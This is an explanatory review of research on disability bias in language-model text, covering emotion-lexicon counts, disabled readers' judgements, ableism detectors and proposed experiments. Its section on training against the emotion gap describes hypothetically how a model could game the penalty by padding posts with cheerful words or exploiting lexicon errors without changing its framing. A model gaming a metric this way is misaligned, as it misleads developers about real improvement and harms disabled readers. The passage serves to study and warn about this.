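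Some critics would rather models did not stand in for disabled people at all. *Large language models that replace human participants* points to a history of non-disabled people speaking for disabled people, including studies that blindfolded sighted participants when they could have recruited blind ones. This objection is strong against replacing disabled people in research, but much weaker against helping a disabled user write a post, because the user can reject the result.

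### Possible causes

Bombieri and colleagues suggest two causes for the double pattern. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model towards answers that people rate highly) and other safety measures. If these discourage negative or ambivalent text, the model learns to err on the side of cheerfulness. The second is web text, which often associates disability with negative emotions. The model would learn this association, and the later training would mask it with optimism.

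This is plausible. BERT, which had no such safety training, completed sentences about disabled people with unusually negative words. But several other explanations fit the same results:

- **Filtered training data.** *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) suggests that developers may make models more positive by removing toxic text before training begins. The evidence is indirect. Models' internal activity resembled human brain activity more closely for positive text than for negative text.
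- **The prompt.** An introduction on social media calls for friendliness, and a prompt about disability invites some account of difficulty.
- **Stories by non-disabled people.** Newspapers and charities have published many accounts of disabled people who suffer and then triumph. A model that learned this plot could produce both the extra sadness and the cheerful ending without any safety training. The finding that models resemble outsiders imitating people with impaired vision fits this explanation.

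The most direct test is to compare a model before and after instruction tuning. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) distinguishes base models, which developers have trained only to continue text, from instruction-tuned models, which they have trained further to follow requests and often to behave safely. Llama 3.1 and Mixtral 8x7B are available in both forms. Bombieri and colleagues used the instruction-tuned form of Mixtral.

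A base model may not follow the instruction "Imagine you are a person with blindness", so both versions of the model should continue the same opening, such as "Hi everyone, I'm blind and this is my first post here. Today". The opening for the non-disabled comparison would leave out "I'm blind and". The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
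| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training adds cheer, and web text supplies the negative link | Sadness gap, little cheer | Sadness gap remains, and all posts become more cheerful |
| Safety training idealises disabled people in particular | Sadness gap, little cheer | Posts about disabled people become more cheerful than others do, so the gap shrinks |
| Training data or the type of post supplies the cheer | Cheerful posts already | Little change |
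| Models copy stories of suffering and triumph | Sadness and triumph already present in posts about disability | Little change in the plot |

Instruction tuning teaches much besides safety, so an increase in cheerfulness would not prove that safety training caused it. Comparing versions saved between the stages of training would help identify which stage did. The base model's training data also needs to be free of text written by earlier chatbots, since the model could have picked up their cheerfulness. The benchmark paper warns that this is uncertain for Llama and Mistral's models, and considers OpenAI's older davinci-002 less likely to have been trained on such text.

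*The Neutral Mask* (2026) used a related method to study politics. It steered a base model and its instruction-tuned version towards a political position by altering their internal activity. The base model's text changed to match, while the instruction-tuned version's text stayed balanced. The paper concludes that alignment training leaves political associations in place but stops them from affecting the text. An internal score shifted equally in both models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the shift depends only on the size and direction of the steering. The difference in the text is more informative. A similar experiment could steer both versions towards sadness and test whether the instruction-tuned model's text changes less when the persona is a disabled person.

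Researchers could test whether web text causes models to associate disability with sadness by training one small model on a collection of web text and another on the same collection with many of the sad passages about disability replaced by neutral ones. If it does, the second model should show a smaller sadness gap between its disabled and generic personas. If the gap stayed the same, the prompts or the emotion lexicon would be more likely causes.

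## Do emotion differences match the harms disabled readers describe?

An emotion gap matters as evidence of bias only if it corresponds to something disabled people object to. Bombieri and colleagues did not test this. They list the lack of disabled evaluators as a limitation and recommend including disabled people as co-evaluators in future studies. No study seems to have combined disabled readers' judgements with counts of the eight emotions in the same texts. The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from research on what disabled readers criticise and from attempts to measure those faults directly.

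### What disabled readers criticise

For *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 online focus groups in which 56 disabled people tried out a chatbot. Each group began with three of six requests, such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job". The participants then asked follow-up questions and discussed the answers. The researchers worded the requests to elicit plenty of material about disability without trying to provoke offensive replies.

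Participants rarely called the chatbot's answers toxic or plainly offensive. More often, they recognised stereotypes they had met in their own lives and the media, such as inspiration porn and non-disabled saviours. They also found that the chatbot focused too much on physical disability, got facts wrong, denied disabled characters autonomy, and portrayed them as sad, lonely and eager to be fixed.

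An emotion count would probably detect only the sadness and loneliness. Inspiration porn adds cheerful words, so it could make a portrayal look better. A factual mistake about wheelchairs or a plot in which other people make the disabled character's decisions might not change the emotion words.

The moderators asked participants whether the chatbot was making assumptions about disability, a question that invites criticism. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of harm readers notice than of how common those harms are.

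### Compliments that disabled people rate as toxic

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) measured some of these judgements in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. They collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate comments for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale, and had four chat models do the same.

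Disabled people rated the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity on average, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Disabled people rated "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" 8.40, while Gemini rated it 2.60. A word count would find mostly pleasant words in both comments.

These are among the largest disagreements in the study, and each comment received only six or seven toxicity ratings on average (1,300 ratings for 200 comments). The overall pattern is more reliable. The chat models rated openly hateful comments about as toxic as disabled people did, but Gemini, Claude and GPT-4 gave lower ratings than disabled people to comments with implicit bias, such as patronising praise and invasive questions. The difference was largest for Gemini and small for GPT-4.

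| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did on both scales. A panel of non-disabled readers would therefore be a poor substitute for disabled readers when checking an emotion measure.

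The comments came from people addressing or discussing disabled people, whereas Bombieri and colleagues studied posts that models wrote in a disabled person's voice. "I'm proud of my strength" may be less irritating from a blind persona than "you're so strong" from a stranger. The ratings show that pleasant words can offend, but they don't measure how often this happens in generated posts.

### Can a model stand in for disabled readers?

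If chat models could predict disabled readers' judgements, researchers could use them to check thousands of texts. The averages in the table overstate how feasible this is. Llama's mean toxicity rating for ableist comments was only 0.16 below disabled people's, but the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.48. The other three models had correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. OpenAI's moderation tool reached 0.57, although its average score was much lower than any chat model's. Because few people rated each comment, even an ideal model would not have reached a correlation of 1.

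Models can also mistake a discussion of prejudice for prejudice. Claude gave an ableism rating of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people rated the comment 1.33. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in four models asked to identify ableism towards autistic people. The models recognised terms related to autism but often missed offensive connotations, and they tended to match keywords, whereas people considered the context and who was speaking. EmoLex makes a similar mistake when it counts "not a tragedy" as sadness.

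*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language with those of trained members of the disability community. Disabled participants agreed equally with both. They preferred the model's annotations for their consistency and accessible style, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones. In Phutane and colleagues' study, however, disabled readers found models' explanations of ableism generic, clinical and condescending. A model may therefore be useful for some judgements about ableism, but researchers need to check it for each task.

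### Detectors for particular harms

*ABLEist* measures eight named harms instead of emotions. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, wrote conversations between two hiring managers about an applicant for a job as a teacher or software developer. There were 47 applicant profiles, which combined a disability with details such as gender, nationality and caste, plus a baseline profile with none of these. Each model wrote five conversations for each profile and job, for a total of 2,820 across all six.

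Another model, GPT-5-chat-latest, labelled most of the conversations for the presence or absence of each harm. To check its accuracy, the researchers labelled 165 by hand, using definitions they had refined with four experts with personal experience of disability. Even people who had studied the definitions found the task hard. In the first practice round, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.37. It rose to 0.71 by the third round, after the annotators discussed their disagreements.

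The table gives the model's macro F1 for each harm, which is the average of its F1 scores for conversations with and without the harm. The researchers used 100 conversations to choose the model and 60 others to test it again.

| Harm | What counts as an instance | First 100 | Other 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Assuming everyone with a disability has the same traits or needs | 0.75 | 0.78 |
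| Infantilisation | Treating the applicant as less capable or independent | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Technoableism | Presenting technology as a way to fix the disability | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Anticipated ableism | Giving weight to the possible prejudice of clients or parents | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Ability saviourism | Offering help without evidence that the applicant needs it | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring the applicant's identity instead of their qualifications | 0.85 | 0.88 |
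| Superhumanisation | Crediting the applicant with extraordinary abilities | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Tokenism | Valuing the applicant mainly for diversity | 0.97 | 0.85 |

These scores are good enough to detect large differences between groups of texts, but a single label could easily be wrong.

At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled applicants and 43.3% of the baseline ones. Superhumanisation was more common for autistic applicants than for blind applicants or those with cerebral palsy. For example, Gemini generated a line about an autistic developer "who writes bug-free code". Inspiration porn was more common for would-be teachers than for would-be developers, often because the managers imagined the effect on pupils. Perspective and three other tools for detecting toxic text flagged none of the conversations.

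Many of these harms would count as positive in an emotion count. If a manager calls a blind teacher's presence in the classroom "incredibly inspiring" but ignores the applicant's teaching experience, the number of positive words still goes up. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT evaluated two CVs that differed only in their disability-related content. ChatGPT often gave excessive praise to the CV that mentioned disability while subtly playing down the candidate's experience.

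The *ABLEist* figures exaggerate the contrast in one respect. The paper reports that some harms were up to 58 times as common for disabled applicants as in the baseline, but the baseline was one profile, with 60 conversations. Since no harm can appear in more than 100% of conversations, a 58-fold increase implies a baseline rate below 1.8%, or one conversation out of 60.

The definitions are also broad. The researchers give "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else" as an example of technoableism, but some blind applicants might be glad to hear a manager say it. When nearly every conversation about a disabled applicant contains a harm, the overall rate can't show whether a model is slightly or very patronising. Rates for individual harms such as tokenism, or a severity scale, would be more useful.

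### Stories about people with intellectual disabilities

The largest comparison of this kind, *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, 2026), used roughly 25,000 short stories written by five models. According to Disability Scoop, half were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis, in everyday situations such as crossing a street or going to a shop.

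Special Olympics led the study with Oregon State University, and its press release, *Is AI Fair?* (2026), summarises the results. In all five models, characters with intellectual disabilities needed more help and supervision and were often younger, and the stories more often portrayed them as childlike or inspirational. Other characters were also more hesitant to include them.

The age difference is especially informative because it is a plain fact about the stories that no emotion category would register. A story about a ten-year-old happily buying an ice cream can have the same emotion share as one about a forty-year-old doing so. If the prompt gives no age and the model repeatedly makes the character a child, the stories infantilise the group even though they contain no hostile words.

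The result on inspiration appears to conflict with Bombieri and colleagues' word lists, in which "inspire" and "inspiration" were more typical of generic personas. But a story can present a shopper with an intellectual disability as an inspiration without using either word, for example by having the whole shop applaud. The studies also covered different disabilities and kinds of text.

The press release adds that, in some cases, stories about people with intellectual disabilities were over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If each model wrote 2,500 stories per group, a hundredfold difference could mean 2 paternalistic stories in the comparison group and 200 about intellectual disability (8%), or 20 and 2,000 (80%).

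A further difficulty is that GPT-4-Turbo wrote some of the stories and also rated all of them. It might fail to notice paternalism that it considers normal, which would make the problem look smaller. It might also react to the words "intellectual disability" and see paternalism where there is none. The share of stories it flags is

measured rate = (true rate × detection rate) + [(1 − true rate) × false alarm rate]

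Suppose 10% of the stories in each group are paternalistic and the rater detects 90% of them. If its false alarm rate is 2% for stories with no diagnosis and 20% for those that mention an intellectual disability, it will flag 10.8% of the first group and 27% of the second, a 16-point gap due entirely to the rater's false alarms.

Researchers could test for this by removing the diagnosis from a sample of stories and having the model rate them again. An adult whose companion orders lunch for them without asking is still being patronised when the story doesn't mention a disability, so a real difference should mostly remain. People with intellectual disabilities should also rate some of the stories, presented in plain language or read aloud.

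Special Olympics has published athletes' reactions, but the athletes were responding to the study's findings, not the stories. Renee Manfredi, an athlete from Hawaii, said, "Yes, I may need more support, but I am also more than that." Her comment shows why dependence is hard to score. A story that shows someone getting help is not necessarily false or insulting, and a model that never mentioned support would misrepresent people who rely on it. Readers are more likely to object when help is all the story shows, or when nobody asks the character what they want.

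### The same words, with different treatment

The following two texts are about the same person.

| Maya's mother decides | Maya decides |
| --- | --- |
| At thirty, Maya, who is blind, was afraid of the move. Her mother chose the flat, signed the lease and paid the deposit. Maya was happy. Her mother was proud of her. | At thirty, Maya, who is blind, chose the flat, signed the lease and paid the deposit. Her mother was afraid of the move. Maya was happy. Her mother was proud of her. |

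In the left text, Maya does nothing, and her mother's pride sounds like praise for a child. In the right text, Maya rents a home and reassures a worried parent by managing well. Many readers would find the first text patronising, but few would object to the second.

The two texts contain the same 32 words in a different order, so EmoLex, or any other list that scores words one at a time, gives them identical emotion shares. Masking the word "blind" would not change this, and a search for distinctive words would find none. VADER would also give both texts the same score, because neither contains a negation, a "but" or any of the other features that make it adjust a word's rating.

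The two texts differ in who acts and who feels. On the left, Maya is the subject of "was afraid" and "was happy". On the right, she is the subject of "chose", "signed", "paid" and "was happy". A researcher could count the disabled character's decisions and actions, then compare the total with the count for the same character when the prompt names no disability. A language model could do most of the sorting, since identifying who did what doesn't require an opinion about disability.

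### What emotion counts are still good for

Emotion words are still worth counting despite these blind spots. Bombieri and colleagues defend lexicons as explainable and reproducible. If a post has a high sadness share, anyone can list the words responsible and decide whether they belong in the count. A model that rates a story as paternalistic can also generate a reason, but that reason may not be what produced the rating.

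A fixed lexicon will also give the same post the same score in ten years. Companies update or withdraw the models that researchers use as raters, which is partly why *ABLEist* released a small open model trained to detect its eight harms. Lexicons are also cheap enough to run on millions of posts.

Emotion differences are most useful for choosing which texts to read. Suppose 10% of 10,000 generated posts are patronising, but 20% of the 500 with the highest joy shares are. Reading those 500 would uncover about 100 patronising posts, compared with about 50 in a random 500. The researcher should also read a random sample, because a post like the one in which Maya's mother decides everything would never stand out by its emotion scores.

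### A direct test with disabled readers

Researchers could ask disabled people to rate how patronising, pitying and believable they find some of the posts that Bombieri and colleagues released. The researchers could then check how well the emotion shares predict those ratings.

A test of whether emotion scores match readers' objections should include only posts by disabled personas. If researchers also included posts by "a person", readers might find the disabled personas' posts more patronising and EmoLex might score them as sadder. The two measures would then correlate even if sadness had nothing to do with the readers' objections. A useful measure should also help predict which of two posts by a blind persona will bother blind readers more.

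Several people would have to read each post, since they will disagree. If *r* is the typical correlation between two readers' ratings, the reliability of the average of *k* readers is

reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If *r* is 0.3, the average rating from five readers has a reliability of 0.68, and the average from ten has a reliability of 0.81. With 300 independent posts, an observed correlation of 0.3 between sadness and the average rating would have a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.4, which would be precise enough to tell whether sadness is a useful warning sign.

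Average ratings can hide lasting disagreements. If half the readers like a post about resilience and half find it insulting, its average rating will look neutral. Researchers should therefore report how widely ratings vary and whether people with the disability in question judge a post differently from other disabled people.

### Why the gap is a bad training target

A developer who regards the emotion gap as a fault might train a model to eliminate it. The training process would reward the model for making this sum as small as possible:

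penalty = sum over the eight emotions of (disabled share − generic share)²

The easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to add cheerful words. Suppose a post by a disabled persona has 50 emotion words, of which 6 express sadness (12%) and 15 express joy (30%), while the generic posts average 10% sadness and 35% joy. Adding 6 joy words and 4 anticipation words changes the shares to

sadness share = 6 / (50 + 10) = 10%

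joy share = (15 + 6) / (50 + 10) = 35%

Both gaps are now zero. The post still has the same six sadness words, so the model has only added more cheerful words and has not removed any negative framing. If disabled people's own posts had a sadness share of 22%, as in the earlier invented example, the model's posts would now be 12 points away from them instead of 10. Training that closed the gaps with generic text would therefore have made the idealisation worse.

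The model could take other shortcuts, such as leaving out inaccessible buildings and hostile strangers, or mentioning blindness once and then describing its usual details, such as yoga and pasta. It could also exploit errors in the lexicon, for example by writing "I am blind" instead of "I live with blindness". If the Reddit posts were the target instead, the model could match their emotion shares by making every disabled persona miserable.

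Developers may already have made a milder version of this mistake. If Bombieri and colleagues are right that training against offensive text caused the excess cheer, rewarding a pleasant tone has already produced idealised portrayals. Researchers can make the same mistake when they interpret results. *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models*, which measured sentiment and regard in personas and stories from three models, treats GPT-4's more positive text as a sign of better bias mitigation than in GPT-3.5. By that standard, text that praises disabled people for getting out of bed could score as less biased, although the paper warns about inspiration porn.

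The emotion gap is safer to use as a check on changes that developers make for other reasons. For instance, they might train a model on varied accounts by disabled people that include jobs, hobbies, boredom and anger at bad design. Gadiraju and colleagues' participants similarly recommended training data on diverse identities from disability-positive sources. A drop in sadness would then be an improvement if it happened because the personas had more to talk about than disability, but not if it happened because the model had added gratitude to every paragraph.

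No published attempt at mitigation seems to have measured the eight emotions before and after. *Examining and Mitigating Ability-bias in LLMs via Self-Reflection* (Iyer, Jha and Pradhan, 2025) used a chain of prompts to make models reflect on their own answers, and reports that the answers improved. Someone could repeat this with the social media prompts and measure emotion shares, the number of decisions the disabled persona makes, and disabled readers' ratings before and after the reflection. If joy rose but the personas still made no decisions and readers still found them patronising, the method would have changed only the tone.
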